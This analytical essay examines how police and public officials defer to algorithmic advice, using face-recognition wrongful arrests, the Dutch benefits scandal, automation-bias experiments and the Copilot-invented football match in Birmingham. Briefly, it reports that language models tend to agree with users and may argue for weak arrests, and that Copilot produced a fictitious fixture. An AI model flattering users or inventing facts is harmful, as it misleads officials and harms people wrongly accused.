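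By the usual account, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face recognition software matched his photograph to an image of a shoplifter, and the police chief later blamed poor detective work rather than the software. If so, following the match did not protect the detectives from blame. The case is an exception to the rule that needless action stays hidden, because a wrongly identified man can prove the mistake by showing that he is not the person in the picture.

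The chief's criticism of the detectives may have been fair, since a face match is only a lead and they could have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone. But it leaves out the people who bought the software and decided what officers had to check before relying on a match. Green similarly argues that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto frontline staff.

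Responsibility may be unclear even before anything goes wrong. Adensamer and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody can say who is responsible for a particular case. Managers choose the system, developers build it, other staff fit it into the daily work, auditors evaluate it, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Some of these people may work for other organisations. The person affected then has trouble finding anyone who can answer for the result. When an inquiry begins, the caseworker's name is the easiest to find because it is on the file.

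Adensamer and colleagues argue that people should never be held responsible for more than they had the power to decide. They say an employer cannot hold staff accountable for an algorithm's discrimination if it has not enabled them to examine the algorithm. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they built a prototype tool called Vera, in which an organisation records who performs each task, who bears the consequences of a failure and who has the authority to change or stop the system. The tool flags tasks that nobody is responsible for and people who would have to answer for something they cannot change. The pandemic prevented the planned case studies, so the tool's effect on how organisations assign blame is unknown.

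If staff expect blame for missed harm whether or not they followed the advice, the model predicts caution rather than adherence. Suppose an officer expects an extra penalty of 5 for any missed harm. A missed harm then always counts as 9 for her, and she acts when the risk is above 10%, whatever the advice. She would override "no action" advice more often than an officer without this fear. Blame makes advice binding only if she expects more trouble for an error made against the advice than for the same error made following it. An inquiry that criticises an officer for trusting a bad score may therefore make her colleagues more willing to raise a low one, but also lead to more needless action.

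### Answering for accuracy and answering for compliance

Accountability can lead to deference, even though people who must answer for their decisions usually take more care over them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Adensamer and colleagues, who cite this research, explain that people who feel accountable examine a decision more thoroughly and draw on more information. They suggest that direct contact with the people affected might have a similar effect.

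This finding is compatible with the penalty model because they concern different kinds of accountability. An official who is accountable for accuracy is held responsible for any mistake, whether or not she followed the advice. Suppose this accountability doubles her loss from each error, from 1 to 2 for a needless action and from 4 to 8 for a missed harm. She still acts when the risk of harm is above 20%, since 2 / (2 + 8) gives the same threshold as 1 / (1 + 4). But she now has twice as much to lose from a mistake, so she has more reason to phone a witness or read the old file.

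An official who is held accountable for following the advice is penalized for departing from it, even if she turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess discuss this variant too. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 for every departure, the thresholds in the example become 10% after "act" advice and 30% after "no action" advice. If the penalty rises above 1, she always follows "act" advice, even when she knows there is no danger. She then has no reason to check further, because nothing she found could change what she does.

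Holding officials accountable for accuracy improves their decisions only if superiors can see both missed harms and needless action. If superiors hear only about missed harms, officials will protect themselves by acting needlessly. Compliance with the system is also far easier to check than accuracy. A sergeant can see the same day that an officer changed a risk level, but serious attacks are so rare that it may take years to tell whether her levels are more accurate than the system's. Forces may therefore end up checking compliance without having decided to.

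Superiors do not have to wait for outcomes, because they can examine how an officer reached a decision. A sergeant can ask the duty officer what she found out about the man and whether it fits the level she chose. Both questions are about accuracy, and he can ask them just as well when she left a "low" unchanged.

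## Why staff find it hard to disagree with a system they cannot inspect

The duty officer can tell a sergeant what she found out about the man, but she can say little about why the system is wrong, because she doesn't know how it arrived at "low". According to one argument, this difficulty makes opaque advice binding in practice. To override the advice, an official needs a reason that her superior will accept. That reason has to address what the advice was based on, which an opaque system does not show. She can offer only an impression that differs from the system's result, and she expects her superior to prefer the result, so she says nothing.

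An officer may also assume that the system draws on information she doesn't have, such as an old conviction in another province or a pattern across thousands of cases. Her own evidence then seems like a small part of the information behind the system's result. This assumption is sometimes right, as with the Colorado model, which drew on far more records than a caseworker could read in a meeting. It is much less true of VioGén, because the officer herself supplies the answers it uses.

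### How far the argument holds

Officials need an acceptable reason for disagreeing with a system only if somebody asks for one. Judges in Kentucky rejected release recommendations with a few words on the phone. Even when superiors ask, having to give a reason may not stop officials from disagreeing. Supervisors in Allegheny had to write down a reason and still often rejected the default.

People can also have good reason to reject a system's advice without addressing the grounds for it. If face recognition software wrongly matches a man to a shoplifter, he can show that he was at work at the time. His alibi shows that the match is wrong, even if nobody knows how the software compared the two faces.

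Risk scores are harder to refute in this way. The duty officer cannot prove a "low" score false with anything she learns tonight, because some low-risk women are attacked. New information can only raise or lower the probability, and by how much depends on what the system has already counted. Suppose the score corresponds to a 10% risk of another attack, and the man's appearance at the new flat multiplies the odds by four. If the system has not counted this kind of behaviour, the odds rise from 10:90 to 40:90, a risk of about 31%. If an answer about earlier harassment already covers it, the risk is still 10%. An officer who thinks both equally likely should estimate about 20%. Being unable to inspect the system therefore weakens her case for disagreeing with the score, even before she presents it to a superior.

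Staff can sometimes find fault with an opaque system by watching its results. Allegheny's hotline staff came to doubt one of their tool's two models this way, because they had handled many reports and could compare them. A duty officer with only one case to go on can't make that comparison, and may never hear how the case ended.

Staff who know roughly what goes into a system may be able to give reasons for disagreeing with it, rather than only an impression. The Colorado caseworkers could object to what their score left out because they knew that it came from administrative records. The argument that opacity makes disagreement hard is therefore strongest for officials who have only probabilistic evidence, cannot tell what the system has counted and have to defend an override.

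### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm, a program that derives its rules from past cases, to pick out high-risk applications for childcare benefit. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report that nationality was one of its criteria. Tax employees then checked the selected applications by hand, using further information they already had or requested from the applicants. The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

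According to the usual account, nobody told the reviewers why the model had selected a file, which could have made it harder to clear an applicant. A reviewer who knows that a file was selected because two addresses differ can compare them and close the file, but one who knows only that it is "high risk" cannot tell what would resolve the concern and may keep requesting documents until one is missing. The lack of explanation would also have hidden the role of nationality, although a reviewer who handled enough of these files might have suspected it from the names.

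However, the model only chose whom to check, and did not find anyone guilty of fraud or set the repayments. By the usual account, the authorities read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance over a small mistake, and managers pursued entire groups of parents as suspected fraudsters. Under those rules, a parent with a missing receipt would have owed the same amount even if the reviewer had known every weight in the model. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations, so a fairer model would have removed only part of the problem.

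It is also unclear how many reviewers deferred to the flag. Some may have thought an applicant innocent but acted on the flag anyway, while others may have shared the suspicion. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, in which officials seldom overrode recommendations that fitted a stereotype. Testing this would require data on how often reviewers cleared selected applicants of different nationalities. It is unconfirmed whether the authorities still used the model in 2026.

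### Two errors in a simulated cockpit

An official may also follow wrong advice even when the reason to reject it is on her screen. Research on automation bias began with this problem. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides the bias into two errors. People make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A benefits reviewer makes a commission error if she treats a flagged applicant as a fraudster without looking further, and an omission error if she approves an obviously false claim because it carries no flag. An override log cannot reveal omission errors, because the system gave no warning for the reviewer to override.

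Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on both errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that prompted them when they needed to respond. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid was not.

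Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right in 88 of them, gave no prompt in six and gave a wrong instruction in six. Skitka reports these averages:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed among the six without a prompt | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 (65%) | none given |
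| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one of the students with the aid never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. The group still did better overall because the aid was usually right. On average, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.5 per event when it failed. If the students had relied on it equally however often it failed, it would have done more harm than good once it failed in more than about one event in five. A tool can therefore improve an agency's results on average while leading staff to make mistakes they would not have made without it.

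The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. They could also see the gauges and knew they were accurate, so they had no reason to think the aid had better information. Neither opacity nor a belief in hidden data can explain these errors. Skitka has suggested that people prefer to make as little mental effort as possible, work less hard when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority.

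Airline pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reports that during a simulated flight, a false message warned of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to establish that there was a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They acted on the warning even though they had a professionally acceptable reason to reject it.

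### A number against a written evaluation

Public officials rarely work in such conditions, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found very different behaviour when they gave people an office task. Participants in their three experiments acted as members of a Dutch school board and chose which of three new teachers would not get a permanent contract. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record, inspired the task.

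Alon-Barkat and Busuioc told half their participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had produced it. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The researchers defined automation bias as following the algorithm more readily than the consultants despite the same contrary evidence, but they did not find it.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
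|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm.

These results count against the argument from opacity. Participants overrode the score in about nine cases out of ten, even though it came without reasons and they had heard that it was highly accurate. However, the written evaluation gave them reasons that a colleague had already put on file, and nobody asked them to defend their choice. The duty officer would have to write down the contrary evidence herself. Participants also saw the score and the evaluation side by side in a table and could take their time, whereas Skitka's students had to find the evidence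 on a gauge while steering.

### Stereotypes and the scandal

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the others, she had a typical Dutch name. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against El Amrani, compared with 8.6% against the teacher with the Dutch name.

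This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction. It shrinks and loses significance without the participants who had not read the task properly. Most of it also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Their adherence rose from 6.2% to 12.9% with the Moroccan surname, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group. The gap between these two increases may be due to chance, so the experiment cannot establish that the groups differed, but it gives little direct support for selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

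The third experiment had the opposite result. Civil servants followed the score against El Amrani in 5.0% of cases and against the teacher with the Dutch name in 8.3%. They took part a few weeks after the government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of an algorithm in public use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. In support of this, the 498 civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

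Other explanations are possible. The participants came from a survey panel that the government also uses, so they may have wanted to appear fair even though their answers were anonymous. The second experiment also tested citizens while the third tested civil servants, so one cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of the job. If the scandal was responsible, nobody knows how long its influence lasted.

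### Explanations for police officers

If opacity keeps officials from disagreeing with advice, explaining the advice should help them reject it when it is bad. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, came close to testing this with 124 Dutch street-level police officers in spring 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and in each case chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

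The experiment used four versions of each recommendation. The recommended place either matched officers' usual judgement or went against it, and the recommendation came with or without an explanation. For example, interviews had shown that officers expect cash-machine robbers to escape by fast car along the highway, so a recommendation to wait near the highway matched their judgement. The explanation, when given, was that robbery suspects often flee that way.

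Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust in matching advice was about 5.3, with or without an explanation. For advice that went against their judgement, it was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explaining the advice did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

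Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already thought. The evidence is indirect, because it combines two findings: officers trusted advice more when it matched their own view, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. An officer who already favours the highway will probably trust a recommendation to go there, and go, without having been influenced by it. Officers' average trust in advice they disagreed with was still above the middle of the scale, so some may have followed it against their first impression.

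Advice that matches an officer's judgment can still be wrong. An officer whose experience has taught him to suspect the wrong people will see no problem with a system trained on the same arrests. Selten and colleagues warn about this, and add that officers might also reject advice from a system whose designers had removed such errors, because the advice would no longer fit their expectations.

The result for explanations does not settle whether opacity makes advice harder to reject, because each explanation was only one plausible sentence in favour of the recommendation and did not show what the system counted or how much weight it gave to each fact. The officers also knew enough about escape routes to judge the advice for themselves, and there were so few of them that the experiment could have missed a small effect. But there was no sign that a short explanation made officers more critical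 of advice they disliked, and if anything they trusted it slightly more.

More elaborate explanations did no better in a predictive policing experiment with retired police officers and lay people. According to *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), some participants received explanations in text, others in pictures and others in both. None of these forms helped people trust the system appropriately. The combination raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. Such an explanation could even increase deference, because it makes the advice look better founded without helping the officer find its mistakes.

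In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe appropriate reliance on AI in police work as avoiding both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance. Two of them also worked on the Dutch police experiment, so their doubts about explanations are not independent of it. There appears to be no newer experiment with serving officers, and retired officers no longer answer to a superior.

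### What survey experiments leave out

The survey participants chose in private, with no sergeant to answer to, and a school-board member who ignored the score did not have to explain why to anyone. The argument that opacity makes disagreement hard depends on staff having to explain why they rejected a score. Experiments without this requirement can show that people are able to reject an opaque score, but not that they would do so at work.

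Participants also had few decisions to make, one in the school-board task and at most three in the police task. An official who handles 100 cases has to decide how many to check. Suppose the system is right in 95 of them and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 takes 1,000 minutes and reveals five errors, or one for every 200 minutes of work. When people are waiting, an official may reasonably skip most of these checks, and will then miss most of the errors.

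Repeated use makes deference more likely. Researchers have documented automation bias most often in aviation and health care, where staff have worked with reliable systems for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials could become more deferential as they gain experience of systems that perform well, and Selten and colleagues call for research on this. But the students in the experiment made their errors within about an hour of flying, so long experience isn't necessary.

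No teacher would lose a job and no suspect would escape because of an answer in these surveys, and real consequences could change behaviour in either direction. An officer who fears an inquiry may follow a score that she would have rejected in a questionnaire, but one who has to answer for the accuracy of her decision may check it more carefully. The surveys therefore don't show how often officers at work would defer to an algorithm. Selten and colleagues point out that officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, and they recommend field experiments.

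### "Cognitive surrender" in policing

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, is much more pessimistic about police officers' independence. The essay argues from existing research and recent cases and presents no new data. "Cognitive surrender", a term from a working paper by Shaw and Nave, means accepting an AI system's output with little scrutiny instead of using one's own judgement. "Agnotology" is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. Vagle argues that AI tools conceal how they work and discourage further searching by presenting one answer as the best. Officers then stop investigating, and the department can later blame the tool.

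Vagle's main example is Angela Lipps. Police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, after face recognition software linked her to the crime. She had never visited North Dakota and could prove she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after she had spent more than five months in jail. The software's manufacturer had said trained officers must corroborate a match independently. The police admitted "a few errors" and changed their rules on AI, but Vagle could not establish how much they had checked before seeking her extradition. Face recognition remained in general police use in 2026.

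The case is a serious failure to investigate, but it gives little support to the idea that opacity was the cause. Investigators did not need to understand the software to discover that Lipps had been in another state. The failure resembles a commission error, in which people act on a wrong result without looking at the other evidence. We also don't know whether any officer doubted the match. If none did, they adhered to the result without deferring to it, because they had no doubts to set aside.

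The other wrongful arrests that Vagle cites have the same limitation as evidence. They show that some officers rely on bad matches, but not how often officers reject them, because a rejected match does not lead to an arrest or a news story. For automation bias, Vagle relies heavily on aviation research. The Dutch surveys found much more resistance to algorithmic advice, though under easier conditions than a real investigation. "Cognitive surrender" may well describe some police work, but there is no good estimate of how much.

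Vagle also raises a problem that none of these experiments covers. Language models tend to agree with their users, and police forces increasingly use them to write reports and answer questions about law and policy. If an officer asks for arguments in favour of an arrest, the model may supply them even if the case is weak. The officer's decision will then match the advice because the model fitted the advice to it. This could produce an adherence rate close to 100% even if no officer deferred to the model, and the file would appear to show that an independent source had confirmed the officer's view.

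### When staff ignore what they cannot inspect

Opacity can also lead staff to abandon a tool, as the Dutch intelligence officers largely did with their forecasts. Berlin's local police units could not inspect their system either, yet felt strong pressure to follow it.

The two groups probably differed in what they had to justify. The intelligence officers had to give their managers reasons, and a forecast that came without any did not help them. In Berlin, where the force monitored compliance, a unit that ignored the map was more likely to face questions than one that followed it. An official who cannot inspect a system finds it as hard to explain following its advice as rejecting it, so she tends to make whichever choice she will not have to explain.

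If the duty officer also had to justify leaving the level at "low", she could not describe the calculation, because she does not know it. She would have to write about the man and the woman, and the new flat would be hard to leave out.

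## How advice gains weight as it passes between offices

The duty officer knows that she doubted the score, but the colleague who takes over the case in the morning sees only "low risk" with her name beside it, and may reasonably think that the officer who met the woman agreed. If the case goes to court, a judge may see the same two words and suppose that the police have looked into the danger. The score now seems to have the whole police station's backing, although the only person there who examined it thought it was wrong.

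Suppose a face search returns ten candidates, and an analyst thinks the top one has a 30% chance of being the right man. She sends his name to a detective as a "possible match". The detective has not seen the other nine faces and assumes the analyst would not have sent him a poor match. He writes that the software identified the man. A prosecutor reads this as the detective's own finding and assumes he checked it. Neither the detective nor the prosecutor knows about the analyst's 30% estimate.

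The prosecutor in this example has no contrary judgement to set aside, so she is not deferring. Someone in another office had a doubt that might have led her to disagree, but it was not passed on to her. Advice can therefore settle a case even if every official who receives it is willing to disagree.

Offices can also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, the man's appearance at the new flat raised the risk of another attack to 31%, or odds of 40:90. If the next office treats the first office's report as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, it arrives at 160:90, or 64%, though nobody has learned anything new.

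### Three reviews that amount to one

Agencies often respond to worries about a tool by adding reviewers, but extra reviewers help only if they do some checking of their own. Suppose a tool errs in 10% of 10,000 cases, and each reviewer catches 70% of the errors that reach them. Of the tool's 1,000 errors, 300 remain after the first reviewer, 90 after the second and 27 after the third, or 0.27% of all cases. If the second and third reviewers sign because the first one did, the files still carry three signatures, but 300 errors remain, or 3% of all cases.

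| How the reviewers work | Wrong after one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three check independently | 3% | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| The second and third check only half the cases | 3% | 1.95% | 1.27% |
| The second and third rely on the first | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| All three relax and catch only 30% of errors | 7% | 4.9% | 3.43% |

The reviewers in the bottom row take less care because they know others will look too. Together they do slightly worse than one careful reviewer alone.

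Even diligent reviewers miss errors that don't show in the material they read. Suppose that, of 1,000 errors, 700 are visible in the summary that the first office sends on, and the other 300 show up only in material that it keeps. Three hard-working reviewers who all read the summary will catch the same 700 and miss the same 300. To find the rest, one of them has to ask for the original picture or phone the witness.

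### Angela Lipps and two police departments

The wrongful jailing of Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, began with a lead passed between neighbouring police departments. Fargo's police were investigating the fraud but had no face recognition software. West Fargo's police had a licence for Clearview AI's software and say Fargo had often asked to use it, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card used in the fraud through the software, which returned one of Lipps's social-media pictures as a potential lead.

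Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance pictures, their then chief, Dave Zibolski, said in March 2026, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. A match with a surveillance picture would suggest that Lipps had stood at the counter, but a match with the fake card concerns only whose face is on it. As Zibolski pointed out, the person pictured on a fake card need not be the person using it. If the fraudster had copied a photograph of Lipps, the software could have matched her face correctly even though the police had the wrong woman.

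The claim had become stronger by the time Lipps was charged, although no new search had been run. According to the charging documents described in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the software had identified her as the suspect in the surveillance videos.

West Fargo's investigator could have prevented this by stating clearly which picture the search had used. It is not known whether the message to Fargo did so. Lipps's lawsuit claims that an investigator in West Fargo considered her as a suspect based on the same lead and did not seek a warrant. If that is true, the office closest to the search trusted it less than the office that received the result.

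The Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, had the next chance to check the identification. He could have asked West Fargo what it had searched, or looked for Lipps's bank records, which later showed that she had been in Tennessee. Whoever approved the warrant could have asked him the same question, but relied on his account of the evidence. The officers who arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 had a warrant with her name on it and little reason to reopen another state's investigation. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, though Gulf News notes that part of this time also involved unrelated probation violations. Her lawyer seems to have been the first person in the chain whose job was to doubt the identification. After he produced the bank records, the detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges.

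Lipps is suing Fargo and Heck for $10 million, and no court has yet ruled on her claims. In their answer, as described in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, Fargo and Heck stress that other agencies ran the searches. They deny that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further, and say that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties the city does not control. The city admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it. A department that only receives matches still has to decide how much weight to give them, though it may think it needs neither a policy nor training because it doesn't run the software. Fargo has since stopped using West Fargo's results, and its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that it has adopted a formal policy.

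### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County over a false gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled. Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in pictures from school cameras, had mistaken a student's bag of Doritos outside the school for a weapon. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the program issued the alert for review at 7.04 in the evening. By 7.06, two of the school system's safety managers and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it.

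Under the school system's procedure, that should have ended the matter, because police hear of an alert only if the reviewers validate it. But other staff also receive the alerts, "for awareness purposes", and at 7.17 the principal reported this one to the school's police officer. According to the Baltimore Banner, the officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours, and police arrived at 7.23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They had their guns drawn and briefly detained the student, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

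A state inspector general later found that the principal had not seen the cancellation. The principal therefore passed on a warning that three people had already rejected. The school's officer could have asked the safety department whether the alert still stood. Officers at the precinct could have asked who had seen the gun, and would have learned that nobody had. But by then the alert had become a colleague's report of an armed person, which police cannot spend long questioning. Each of them had a good reason to hurry, so the cancellation needed to reach everyone who had received the alert.

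Knowing how rarely these alerts were real would have helped. The Baltimore Banner reported, citing the inspector general's findings, that the school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department.

The review calculation holds only if an error disappears once somebody catches it, and at Kenwood a caught error came back. In the example above, the first reviewer catches 700 of the tool's 1,000 errors. If one in 20 of those corrections fails to reach somebody who then acts on the original result, 35 errors return, more than the 27 that get past three independent reviewers. An agency that adds recipients to get more scrutiny may therefore increase its mistakes. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts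 and, WMAR reports, also warned that the schools lose control of an alert once police are involved. It is unconfirmed whether the schools still used Omnilert in late 2026.

### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police passed on false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, without telling anyone outside the force its source. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group, in which the city council takes advice from the police and other bodies, decided on 16 October that no away fans should attend. The police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before.

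The force later told MPs, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that its intelligence manager had used Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in Britain. Copilot supplied a match against West Ham in November 2023 that never happened. According to the police inspectorate's preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the false match appeared in a written report that the force gave the safety group on 24 October. Some of the report's contents had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Senior officers still approved the report, so it had the authority of police intelligence without the checks that normally justify that authority.

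Copilot's false fixture first reached the safety group eight days after the ban, so it cannot have persuaded members to impose it. Other AI material may have come earlier. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, traces some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October to an AI search. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, though he thought those errors would have been in the commanders' minds. The group then reconsidered the ban using the report of 24 October and left it in place.

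Several people could have stopped the false claims. The intelligence manager could have looked up the fixture in a minute, and the officers who compiled and approved the report could have asked for a source. Members of the safety group could have compared the police account of Amsterdam with official Dutch reports, and the Home Affairs Committee criticised them for not challenging that account. But the members had no way of knowing that a chatbot had produced any of it, so even those who might have distrusted an AI answer had no reason to doubt what looked like a finding by police intelligence officers.

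It had also become hard to tell who was responsible for the ban. The safety group relied on the police for the facts, but Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs that the group, not the police, had made the decision. At a hearing on 1 December, Foster quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account, yet said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

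Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, corrected the error at the same hearing by telling MPs that West Ham had played Olympiacos that day, according to the transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2025). The chief constable, Craig Guildford, blamed the mistake on "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, though others in the force knew by the time of the January hearing. It also thought he had shown little curiosity, since MPs had already asked him about AI in December. The report did not name the source of the match, and even the head of the force passed on a false account of where it came from.

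In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had made no findings of misconduct by then. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, and the inspectorate wants members of safety groups to declare where they have used it.

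### From the police to the court

Judges who receive a police risk score often use it for a purpose it was not built for. Police use the scores to decide how closely to protect a woman, while a judge has to decide whether to restrict a man's freedom or hold him in custody.

The Basque police's questionnaire, known as EPV-R, reportedly reaches judges with the rest of the police file. Its scoring is public, so a judge could in principle check the sum, but it is harder to find out how sure the police were of each answer. Suppose a case has 9 points, below the medium level, which begins above 10, and the officer left two questions blank because the woman was too upset to continue. If blanks add nothing and each question is worth three points, the complete total could be as high as 15. A judge who sees only the final level cannot tell this case from one with 9 points and no blanks. It is unconfirmed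 whether Basque judges still received the score in 2026.

VioGén scores have reached judges too. According to press accounts, a Spanish judge in 2016 refused to grant a woman a restraining order, citing her VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge might have refused on the second ground alone, and her death does not by itself show that his reasoning was poor. But the score was weak support for the refusal. It came largely from what the woman had told the police, so a judge who weighed both her statement and the score was partly counting her answers twice. The ministry's own figures also showed that some women rated low risk were harmed again.

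A court decision can then change what the police do. Spanish police may wait a month longer to review a low-risk case when no court measures are in force, so a judge who refuses an order because the police score is low may also delay the next police review. The officer may have left the level at "low" expecting a judge to assess the danger afresh, but the judge relied on that level to refuse the order.

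### A flag that vanishes from the file

According to press reports from late 2025, the US Border Patrol uses cameras to record number plates and an algorithm to flag vehicles whose routes look suspicious. Agents can then tip off local police, who stop the car for something else, such as speeding or failing to signal. The driver and any court that later examines the stop may hear only about the traffic offence, and not about the algorithm.

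An agent who sees the flag can dismiss it if the route has an innocent explanation, such as a job or a relative near the border. The local officer may know only that a federal colleague is interested in the car. If he finds nothing, he can let the driver go, but only after the stop and perhaps a search. A judge would be well placed to ask how often such flags are right, but only if someone has mentioned the flag. It is unconfirmed how many flags the agents dismiss, how many stops find anything and whether the programme was still running in late 2026.

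### Failures of ordinary police work?

One could object that these cases show careless work rather than anything about algorithms, since police were arresting innocent people on bad leads long before face recognition. Fargo's detectives did not find the bank records that cleared Lipps, and West Midlands Police did not look up a football result. Cooke attributed the force's account of the Maccabi fans partly to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks. An officer with that habit can make the same kind of mistake without Copilot.

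One of the Birmingham errors supports this reply. The report of 24 October claimed that 5,000 police had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers only in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Nobody has traced it to Copilot, yet it reached the safety group in the same document as the false fixture and was questioned as little.

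In a similar case, Minnesota police arrested Kylese Perryman, then 19, in 2021 over a carjacking and robberies and held him for five days. His lawyers say time sheets and phone data show he was elsewhere. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that nobody could establish whether county analysts using face recognition had misidentified him or a detective comparing photographs had. According to one account from the county, the analysts tried the software but the pictures were not clear enough. If so, the police misidentified him by eye and neglected the same basic checks as in Fargo. The case also shows how handovers can hide the source of an error, since it was hard to find out who had made the identification even through a lawsuit.

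These examples show that a human mistake can gain weight in the same way as a machine's, but not that careless individuals are the whole explanation. In Baltimore County, the reviewers did their work properly, and the failure was in how their decision was handled afterwards. In Fargo, better detective work would have saved Lipps, but the detectives also misunderstood what they had received.

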